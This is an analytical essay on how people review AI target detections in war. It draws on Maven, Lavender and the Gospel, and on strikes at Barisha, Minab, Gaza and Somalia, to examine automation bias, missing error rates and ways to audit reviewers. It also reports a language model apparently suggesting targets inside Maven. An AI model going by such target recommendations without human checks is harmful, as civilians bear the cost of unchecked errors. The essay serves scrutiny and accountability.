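In Somalia, the faults were easier to see. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off as the detector found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The algorithms also picked up everything. When the analysts tried the software again, they also changed the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted. This success is a single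 incident, and no one has published a count of the people the algorithms missed.

Reviewers also had to make distinctions that the detectors could not make. In one early case Manson described to Democracy Now!, Microsoft found the subclasses too difficult and cut its detector to two classes, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on a shoulder from a shopping basket, sometimes from as few as three pixels. The simplification probably made the detector's labels more accurate, since "person" is hard to get wrong, but it left reviewers to do the hardest part of the job, distinguishing fighters from civilians, without help from the detector.

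### Products no analyst has checked

Some machine-made intelligence now reaches commanders without anyone reviewing its labels. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the NGA has a standard template telling readers that such a product "has not been touched by human hands". Whitworth said that combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know this. He calls these products "machine-generated GEOINT", according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*.

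Labeling a product as unreviewed is a good idea, because otherwise a targeting officer could mistake a detector's output for an analyst's finding. The notice works only while it stays attached. If an intelligence summary repeats a launcher's location from an unreviewed product but omits the notice, the next reader will probably assume that a person has checked it. A product without a notice hasn't necessarily been reviewed carefully, since even a five-second glance by an analyst counts as human involvement.

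An official quoted by Defense One (2025) set a stricter standard for identifying an enemy. He said that telling combatants from others requires "layers", and that his people always look for corroboration before they claim positive identification. Commanders can follow both practices if they use unreviewed products to decide where to look and corroborated ones to decide what to attack. The public statements don't describe what stops a hurried staff from using unreviewed products to decide what to attack.

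### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He makes semi-autonomous drones and wants to give them more autonomy, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the software can do. The Pentagon's 60 percent figure, which Military Times treats as confirmation, concerns different detectors, and the published accounts don't say whether the test objects were hidden.

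Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Matviyuk says this is to keep civilians from being hit. An operator who watches the whole video can also steer towards a camouflaged vehicle that the software has missed, which an analyst who receives only the boxes drawn by the software can't do. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works for massive offensives with uncamouflaged targets, which implies that the amount of human searching the same software needs varies with camouflage, even within one war.

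Manson told Democracy Now! that US staff supporting Ukraine could find Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could, and that Ukrainian forces once hit a reported launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. She was careful to call the target what the United States "says is a mobile missile launcher". Hitting a launcher that quickly would be impressive, but her account includes no independent confirmation that the target was one.

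### The missing error rates

Nobody seems to have published how often reviewers in a working military unit accept false detections or reject real ones. Classified test reports may contain these figures. The closest public substitutes are O'Callaghan's 95 percent figure, which is consistent with a wide range of rates of wrong rejection, and the Israeli radar experiment, which used simulated marks and 12 analysts.

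Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long staffs take over each decision, and how many sources they use to corroborate a target, for anyone to judge whether the vetting is adequate. Both figures would help, but a reviewer can take time, check several sources and still be wrong. The exercises could measure how often reviewers are wrong. On a practice range, the organisers can record what every vehicle is, and Maven can record who accepted which detection. The corps would only have to compare the two records and publish the error rates by vehicle class and weather.

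## What particular strikes and campaigns show

Because error rates are unpublished, most public knowledge of review in war comes from strikes that killed civilians and were later reconstructed by journalists, casualty monitors or investigators. In these strikes, a detector may have named an object wrongly, or people may have misjudged who was using the object or relied on old information, even if the detector was right or played no part. Better label review can prevent only the deaths that follow from a wrong label, so it helps to identify which claim was false in each strike.

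### Barisha: a correct detection

In late October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Its account of Maven's role relies on Manson's book.

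The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

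As far as anyone outside the military can tell, the detector correctly reported a vehicle, and an analyst doing label review should have accepted the box. The detector didn't determine whether the people inside were fighters. Somebody had to decide that at night, within minutes, with American troops close by. Public accounts don't include what the commander knew about the vehicle beyond its position and movement, or whether anybody looked for further evidence.

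At Barisha, the detector found a vehicle that the observers had missed, which probably led to the two deaths, although high recall is usually counted as a gain. Most of the extra vehicles a detector finds in an inhabited area are civilian, and each gives a commander another chance to misjudge who is inside. If Barakat's account is true, the two people also died because nobody could say, or found out in time, whose vehicle it was.

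The evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. The dead men's names are known, and a survivor has described the attack. The claim that they were farm workers rests largely on his account, which the military disputes. The evidence for Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting, which she published about seven years after the raid.

### Minab: an old entry in a database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials put the death toll above 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026).

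The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The wall separating the school from the compound was built some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school also had its own website.

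A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital system that was not connected to the main database from which the military develops targets. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility when the war began.

No public account describes a detector that labeled the school as a military object. The false claim seems to have come from the database entry, which people had written. Reports differ on what the software did with that entry. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’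 led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

### Was the software to blame?

In March, officials investigating the strike on a school in Iran considered whether AI models or other data-processing tools had caused the error, and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said people were responsible. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, blames the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection" rather than the presence of AI.

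In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, giving the software a larger role than earlier accounts had. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that the investigators named faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI as contributing causes. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to attack, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

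The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody has reported a malfunction. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates that its software was the cause. Staff could still have relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all.

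An invented example shows how much such a misunderstanding can matter. Suppose 1 in 100 entries in a target database is badly out of date, and the staff believe their software flags 90 percent of those entries. They will think that only about 1 in 1,000 unflagged entries is outdated. If the software doesn't check for this at all, the true figure is still 1 in 100. On a list of 1,000 unflagged targets, the staff would expect one outdated entry when there are about ten. This is the second form of automation bias, except that the missing flag concerns a record rather than an object in an image.

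It is less clear that a slower staff without Maven would have spared the school. People had failed to correct the database entry for years before the war, and a planner with a whole day could have copied the same mistake, but could also have opened a recent satellite image. Minab is one of the cases where an image alone gives a reviewer good grounds to reject a target, because the yard had play markings, which military compounds rarely have. The reports of "dated imagery" could mean either that the staff used pictures from before about 2017 or that they had newer ones and did not look closely. Public accounts don't settle which, and each failure would need a different remedy.

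Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The analyst's note and the commercial images support this view because they show that the United States could have learned what the building was. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike at Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

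### The unpublished inquiry

So far, only officials speaking anonymously have described the outcome of the Pentagon's own investigation. In May, a US commander told Congress that the inquiry was nearing its end. He said it was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is hard to reconcile with satellite images, which show a separate, walled-off school.

In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site in Minab, Iran. Later that month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to Crust News (2026), a small outlet that relays Bloomberg, by October the report had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to Defense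 Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be published until after the elections of 3 November.

On 10 November, Hegseth declared every operation he had overseen lawful and called claims of civilian harm "slander". *Debunking Pete Hegseth's Bullshit Impeachment Defense* (Turse, 2026) disputes both statements. News coverage up to early December contains no sign that the Pentagon has released the report. The outdated entry is well supported by several news organisations' reporting and the satellite images. The claim that staff over-relied on Maven depends mostly on one news organisation's unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot yet check what those staff saw on their screens.

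### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender, an Israeli system that critics often cite in debates about reviewing AI targets, rates people by how closely data about them resembles data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It does not detect objects in images. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the system gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a messaging group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

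According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, and mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. The sources also said that an early manual check of several hundred names had found about 90 percent to be correct. If that rate applied to all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

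A check of sex could have caught only those mistakes in which the person listed was a woman. Of 1,000 people on such a list, 100 would be there wrongly. If all 100 are men, the check removes none of them. If half are women, perhaps because a militant's old phone now belongs to his sister, it removes 50, and about 5 percent of the remaining names are wrong. The check is quick and fairly reliable, but knowing that someone is a man is almost no help in judging whether he is a fighter. Taking two minutes over the same question would have helped very little.

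The 90 percent figure is a doubtful guide to the whole campaign. Intelligence staff judged the sample, and their information may have been wrong. The sources said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold, and a lower threshold normally adds less certain cases. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would make the system score such people highly. Even when the identification was correct, the target's location could be out of date. According to the sources, some strikes hit family homes after the intended target had left, because nobody had checked again just before the attack.

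The Israeli military says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denies using any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones.

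Later reporting also conflicts with the idea of a uniform 20-second check. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction, and that after it began, they required one. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops had skipped even that. Requiring one piece of corroboration is a weak standard, but it differs from listening for a man's voice. Practice may well have varied between units and over time. Abraham's account is credible evidence that some officers checked almost nothing, but it can't show what share of the strikes they approved.

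The Gospel, a separate system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It is more relevant to image review, but it reportedly combines several kinds of intelligence, and analysts can rarely see a building's military use from above. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with the 50 a year that staff had once produced, and that the military attacked half of the machine's targets. The rest may include errors that reviewers caught, but also valid targets that the military lacked the aircraft to attack or did not need to.

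The Israeli military has said its aim for the Gospel is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is evidence that both are right if the person works without seeing the recommendation, but it is much weaker evidence if the person sees it first. In that case, an organisation that treats a high match rate as a goal may also discourage the rejections that make review useful.

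### Iraq and Syria: AI in the campaign, uncertainty about the strike

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes at seven locations in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. She said that every step involving AI ended with a human check. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, reportedly a civilian, was among the people killed in Iraq.

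Moore's statement covers a set of strikes and a general procedure, and public information does not connect a particular detection with his death, so his death doesn't show that a detector made a mistake. An algorithm could have labelled an ordinary building or vehicle as a threat, and a reviewer could have accepted the label. A detector could also have found a real weapons store, and the strike on it killed him because he was nearby. Or analysts could have chosen the target from other intelligence. Better label review would have saved him only in the first case.

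As Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. Outsiders therefore can't compare civilian deaths in strikes with and without the algorithms.

### Somalia: a before-and-after comparison

Maven reached the US special forces at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars counted alleged US strikes in the country, and the civilians they reportedly killed, for two years on each side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals. The deaths per strike and the ratios in this table follow from them:

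| | Two years before | Two years after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

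The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, random variation would produce a gap this large roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single attack on a crowded house can change the average.

A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven. The two years before Maven also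 include some months under the new rules, so the table's before-and-after split does not cleanly separate the old policy from the new one.

Strike counts from later years offer a rough test of the alternative explanation. The United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and 190 in the first part of Trump's second term, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, citing the Guardian. The latest increase followed an early 2025 directive that gave commanders more freedom to strike. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 124, nearly double the previous record of 63 in 2019. Strikes became rarer under Biden even though computer vision improved and spread during his presidency, so their number seems to follow presidential policy more closely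 than the state of the software.

Maven may still have contributed to the additional strikes once the rules allowed them, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. In that case, it could have led to more deaths without making any single strike less accurate. It could also have kept deaths under the looser rules lower than they would otherwise have been, by helping some crews see civilians.

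It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms for a time, so Maven may have been at the base for part of the "after" period without influencing many strikes. Manson's book reports that the first models' detection accuracy in new terrain was below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi's article does not say these figures apply to Somalia, whose drone footage had supplied the early training data.

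Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Airwars figures support that cautious conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. A comparison would be more informative if it included another country where the same rules changed but Maven was not introduced. The best evidence would be a record of which strikes started from a detection, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

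### The USS Vincennes

People who worry less about over-reliance on machines often cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser. On 3 July 1988, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. In the usual telling, the crew overrode a correct machine, which would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion.

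Aegis supplied altitudes and codes that the crew had to read, compare and pass on, rather than an identification they could accept or reject. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to follow the readings over time, while the ship was fighting Iranian boats. The Navy's inquiry found that the equipment had worked and that stress had probably led crew members to distort the data so that it fitted the attack they expected.

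The crew seem to have believed they were reporting what the machine showed, so they may not have distrusted it. At Minab, by contrast, staff apparently trusted the software to warn them about something it did not check. A force that responds to one of these failures by telling its people to trust the machine less, or more, could make the other failure more likely. In both cases the useful information existed, but the people deciding on the attack did not get it in a form they could use.

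The Vincennes incident is weak evidence about modern image review. It is a single case from almost forty years ago, and the crew were reading radar and transponder data while they believed they were under attack. An analyst checking satellite images of a farmyard usually has a picture to look at and is not under threat, but may also see what they expect to see if they have been told all morning that launchers are in the area.

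### Errors nobody records

The public evidence does not show, in any of these cases, that an analyst accepted a detector's wrong class name and a strike followed, which is the error that label review exists to catch. Such strikes may be rare, but they would also be very hard to recognise from outside. If a missile destroys an irrigation truck that an analyst has confirmed as a launcher, the official record shows a destroyed launcher unless somebody examines the wreck. Relatives may report the driver's death, but they can't know that a detector had flagged the truck. At Barisha, the detector's role did not become public for about seven years.

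Large disasters are also more likely to attract investigators than small ones. Reporters and the UN examined Minab because more than 150 people died there, most of them children. A strike that kills one man on a remote road in Somalia may be known only through rumour. The US command for Africa acknowledges six civilian deaths in Somalia over all its years of operations, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera. Even the number of failures is disputed, apart from the question of which ones involved software.

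In the Iran campaign, the number of strikes is better known than the number of mistakes. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while news media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Dividing the one known mistaken strike on a school by 13,000 would understate the error rate if investigators have missed other mistakes.

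Successful rejections leave the least trace. When an analyst recognises that a flagged object is an irrigation pipe and dismisses it, nobody dies and journalists have no strike to investigate. Suppose one unit receives 10,000 false detections and rejects all but 10, while another receives 20 and also lets 10 through. If each unit then attacks its ten wrong objects, newspapers could report the same number of mistaken strikes for both, although the first unit's reviewers missed one false detection in a thousand and the second unit's missed half.

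## What improves review, and how to audit it

Most proposals for better review are based on trials of other tasks, and several are based on no trials. In this table, "none" means that no experiment described here tested the remedy.

| Remedy | Evidence from identifying targets | Nearest evidence elsewhere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | The West Point cadets did this, but no group did otherwise | Naming objects with and without a suggested class | Extra seconds per image |
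| A second independent reader | Simulated votes by people who saw the same marker | Solar panels in aerial images | More staff, more real targets rejected |
| Another sensor or source | None | A simulated Mars landing | Sensor time and mental effort |
| Calibrated confidence | Experts who knew an aid's overall precision | Online quiz questions | New test data for each region |
| Explanations | None | Laboratory decision tasks | Reading time, misplaced trust |
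| Training | Cadets compared with the public | Radiologists with more and less experience | Teaching time |
| A limit on items per hour | None | A mathematical model of camera operators | Boxes nobody reviews |
| An "unable to tell" option | None | None | Follow-up checks |
| Sending only doubtful cases to people | None | Swedish breast screening | Confident errors escape |

### Judging first

An analyst who names the vehicle before seeing the detector's class name can't copy it. In the relabelling experiment by Penquitt and colleagues, showing people a suggested class raised its share of their answers by up to 16.8 percentage points, so hiding the suggestion should remove that influence. The experiment measured influence, though, and a suggestion can also lead people towards the right answer.

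Kong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI, using a task unrelated to military targets. The study compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to stop and think, including one that made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less.

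The software could show the box but hide the class name and score until the analyst has answered. If the detector looks only for launchers, however, the box alone reveals the label, so the software would also have to draw some boxes around ordinary vehicles. Spending ten extra seconds on each of the 585 boxes an hour in the earlier example would require about 1.6 more analysts. The log would then hold two answers per box, one from before the analyst saw the label and one from after, and a supervisor could see how often analysts changed their answers after seeing the label.

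### A second reader or a second source

Independent votes produced fewer false marks than sequential review when students looked for solar panels in the Negev. But showing reviewers the same information on screen can make their votes less independent. In the drone simulation, a majority vote of eight people was still wrong more often than right when all eight had seen the same wrong colour. The second analyst should therefore see neither the detector's label nor the first analyst's decision. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, checking the 131 accepted boxes a second time would require more than four additional analysts at two minutes per box.

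Adding a different sensor probably helps more than adding another analyst, and a better detector can't replace that sensor. In the model by Kong and colleagues, if an AI becomes more capable by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected share of its cues that the person already has stays the same. A bigger network that looks at the same photograph is therefore likely to keep repeating much of what the analyst can see, though different training data could change the overlap. Kong and colleagues suggest training an AI to supply what its user lacks, which for an image analyst might mean radar returns or the vehicle's earlier movements.

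The closest trial of extra evidence involved a decision about a Mars landing, not military targets. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies of 90 people each. Participants played a commander who had to decide whether a probe should land. They studied six charts of the proposed descent, made a decision, saw the advice of an "AI Mission Computer" and then decided again. Some groups had first seen the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, while others never saw this context.

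In the second study, the computer was right in only 60 percent of scenarios and failed under one weather condition. When it was wrong, people with the context ended up agreeing with it less often, at a rate that fell towards 40 percent. The effect of context was statistically significant. These people also reported more effort and mental demand.

In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, the comparison groups never got the context, and everyone judged the landing before seeing the advice on it. The study therefore supports giving people more evidence but provides little evidence about judging first, although the researchers present it as a test of the order in which people see information. The groups with context also learned the computer's verdict on the conditions, which was always correct, and this may explain part of their advantage. Each group had about 15 people, who had no time limit.

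Two details are still useful for target review. First, the context helped people see the conditions in which the computer failed. A reviewer might similarly benefit from an on-screen note that the ground is covered in snow and the detector has been tested only in deserts. Second, a checklist that required some participants to mark each of the six charts "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, without a statistically significant improvement in their decisions.

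### Confidence, explanations and training

Telling people how reliable a machine is doesn't ensure that they use the information well. Even when the Israeli analysts knew that the machine's marks were right only a third of the time, they missed more targets with the marks than without any. A calibrated score for each mark might work better, because it would show analysts which ones to doubt. Setter and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it.

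Kong and colleagues estimated that their quiz-takers would have gained about 2.6 percentage points by giving GPT-4o's answers the right weight, but almost nothing by doing so with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In the researchers' own model, someone who double-counts evidence they share with the AI can do better by discounting its answers somewhat, so telling people to take a calibrated score at face value could make their decisions worse.

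Explaining the AI's answers to reviewers does not necessarily improve their review. Kong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations can also be unstable. Srivastava and colleagues note that small changes in the input can dramatically change the explanations produced by LIME and SHAP, two common methods.

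An explanation for the farmyard truck might be a heat map that highlights the long object on the bed. The map would show which pixels raised the score, but an irrigation pipe in the same place could produce the same map. A named feature, such as a cradle two metres wide behind the cab, would be more useful because the analyst could check whether it is there.

Governments favour training over other ways to improve review, but there is little experimental evidence that it works. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped the cadets, but nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. In the nine-country survey, people with a little knowledge of AI switched to its advice more often than people with almost none, which is a reason to be wary of short courses. A course in which analysts practise on the detector's real mistakes seems more promising than a general introduction to AI, and a force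 could test this cheaply by training half of a new intake first.

### Limits, "unable to tell" and routing

An hourly limit protects the time for each check only if the force decides what happens to the boxes left unchecked, such as the 285 an hour that ten analysts could not reach in the earlier example. The limit removes lack of time as an excuse for careless checks, but it can't make analysts look carefully.

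An "unable to tell" button costs almost nothing to add, and its value can be estimated from signal detection theory. Suppose the sharp reviewer, who would otherwise accept 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of false boxes, now accepts or rejects only the clearer cases:

| Decision | Boxes with launchers (90) | False boxes (495) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 64 | 11 |
| Unable to tell | 24 | 143 |
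| Reject | 2 | 341 |

Precision among the accepted boxes is now 85 percent instead of 62. If analysts then check the 167 unclear boxes against a different source, at the same rates of 90 and 10 percent, they accept a total of 86 launchers and 25 false boxes. A reviewer forced to choose at once would have accepted 81 launchers and 50 false boxes. The second check reduces both kinds of error but requires 167 more checks. None of this works if hurried staff treat "unable to tell" as tentative approval.

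Routing saves labour by sending people only the cases the model scores as uncertain. Radiologists in the Swedish trial had 44 percent less to read, but at least one of them still read every examination. A targeting cell that let confident detections through unread would depend entirely on the scores, which can be as misleading as those of the Air Force's experimental system. It would be safer to adapt the Swedish arrangement by having one person check every detection and a second check the uncertain ones and a random sample of the confident ones.

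### The cost of delay

Commanders can object that slower review gets people killed. A launcher that drives off during a second check may fire on a city an hour later, and nobody will attribute those deaths to the review. The objection has some force because a staff could underestimate the harm done by launchers it lets go. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people consistently blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equally bad.

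In the example, an independent second check loses 8 more launchers but keeps about 45 other vehicles off the list. If the delay lets another 7 launchers escape, the check loses 15 launchers in total. It is then worth making unless losing a launcher is more than three times as bad as striking the wrong vehicle. A commander might reasonably judge that it is when missiles are already falling on a city.

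Speed matters less when weapons are scarce. A force with 60 missiles hits about 37 launchers if its target list is 62 percent correct, and about 56 if the list is 94 percent correct and the launchers stay where they are. Many targets don't move, and analysts have time to check a recent photograph of a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. It makes sense to base the amount of review on how soon the target could disappear or do harm.

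### Planting known errors

A high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful review. Suppose 90 of 100 boxes are correct. A skilled reviewer rejects 18 of them, 9 correct and 9 false, and lets 1 false box through. Someone who rejects 18 boxes at random lets about 8 false boxes through. A supervisor who knows only the rejection rate can't tell them apart. The rate also rises when the detector gets worse, even if the reviewers stay the same.

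Airports get around this problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they slipped old mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work.

A targeting cell could plant known false detections. The auditors would take vehicles known to be something else, from ground identification or much sharper images, and box them with the label "missile launcher" and a plausible score. They should also plant real launchers, because a reviewer who suspects that every test is a false box can pass by rejecting more. Images with an unmarked launcher at the edge would test whether analysts notice what the detector missed.

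Testing is riskier here than at an airport because an accepted test box could enter a target file. The software has to remove the box before that happens, without showing the reviewer, and a person outside the cell should confirm the removal. The safest source of test boxes is old imagery of a training range, but analysts may recognise the place. Test boxes also have to be as confusing as the detector's real mistakes. Auditors know only the mistakes that somebody eventually caught, which are probably the easier ones, so the measured error rate may well be too low.

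### What 60 planted errors can show

If reviewers accept none of 60 planted false boxes, their true rate of wrong acceptance could still be about 5 percent. At a rate of exactly 5 percent, they would have a 4.6 percent chance (0.95 to the 60th power) of rejecting all 60. The upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

If the reviewers accept 6 of the 60, the best estimate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20 percent. When false boxes are common, precision varies greatly across that range. With 495 false boxes and 81 accepted launchers, precision is 76 percent if reviewers accept 5 percent of the false boxes and 45 percent if they accept 20 percent.

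Planting more boxes would make the estimate more precise. With about 385, an estimated acceptance rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of 3 points. If analysts accepted none of 300, that would suggest a rate below 1 percent. Reviewing 385 boxes at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, which is little for a cell that works around the clock, but building them would take much longer.

The figures describe the cell as a whole, not each analyst. If ten people share the 60 boxes, each sees six, and a person who rejects all six could still have a true error rate of almost 40 percent. The calculation also assumes independent tests, whereas 60 pictures of the same irrigation truck would mostly show how people handle that truck.

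### Re-checking past decisions

Planted images show how reviewers perform on cases the auditors chose. To learn how they perform on ordinary work, auditors also have to randomly sample past acceptances and rejections. The people who re-check these cases should not know what the first reviewer decided, and they should have better evidence, such as sharper imagery from a later date. If they have only the same blurred image, they may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

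In 100 hours of the earlier example, the sharp reviewer accepts about 13,000 boxes and rejects about 45,500. Auditors who check 200 acceptances should find about 76 wrong, or 38 percent, give or take 7 points. If they check 200 rejections, they should find about 4 that contained launchers. Scaled to all 45,500 rejections, that is about 900 wrongly rejected detections, with a confidence interval of about 350 to 2,300. A force that worries about lost targets therefore has to sample many more rejections than acceptances.

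Some cases will remain unresolved, and the auditors should report them separately. If 60 of the 200 acceptances turn out wrong and 40 can't be settled, the error rate is between 30 and 50 percent. Dropping the 40 would give 37.5 percent and hide that uncertainty. Neither sample covers objects the detector never flagged, so auditors also have to search some footage without boxes.

### What states have agreed

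States have agreed that automation bias is a problem, but not on how to measure it. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn et al.). The provision covers people who use military AI or approve its use, so it applies to image analysts as well as commanders. It sets no error rate that trained people should achieve.

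A United Nations expert group has worked on a separate text under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The text covers weapons that can select and attack targets without anyone's approval, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It therefore seems not to cover software that only recommends targets to a person.

Kahn and colleagues quote the group's May 2025 draft as calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require measuring it, but the clause doesn't specify how to do that or how much bias would be acceptable.

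Delegations were still disputing the draft's wording on 3 September 2026, a day before the group finished. According to the automatic transcript of that day's debate (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Peru supported the provision on automation bias. Britain objected to "feasible", apparently in the paragraphs on bias, which it considered weaker than the earlier "as far as possible". The United States wanted a clearer link between such measures and compliance with the law of war. Several delegations regretted that the draft no longer required systems to be explainable.

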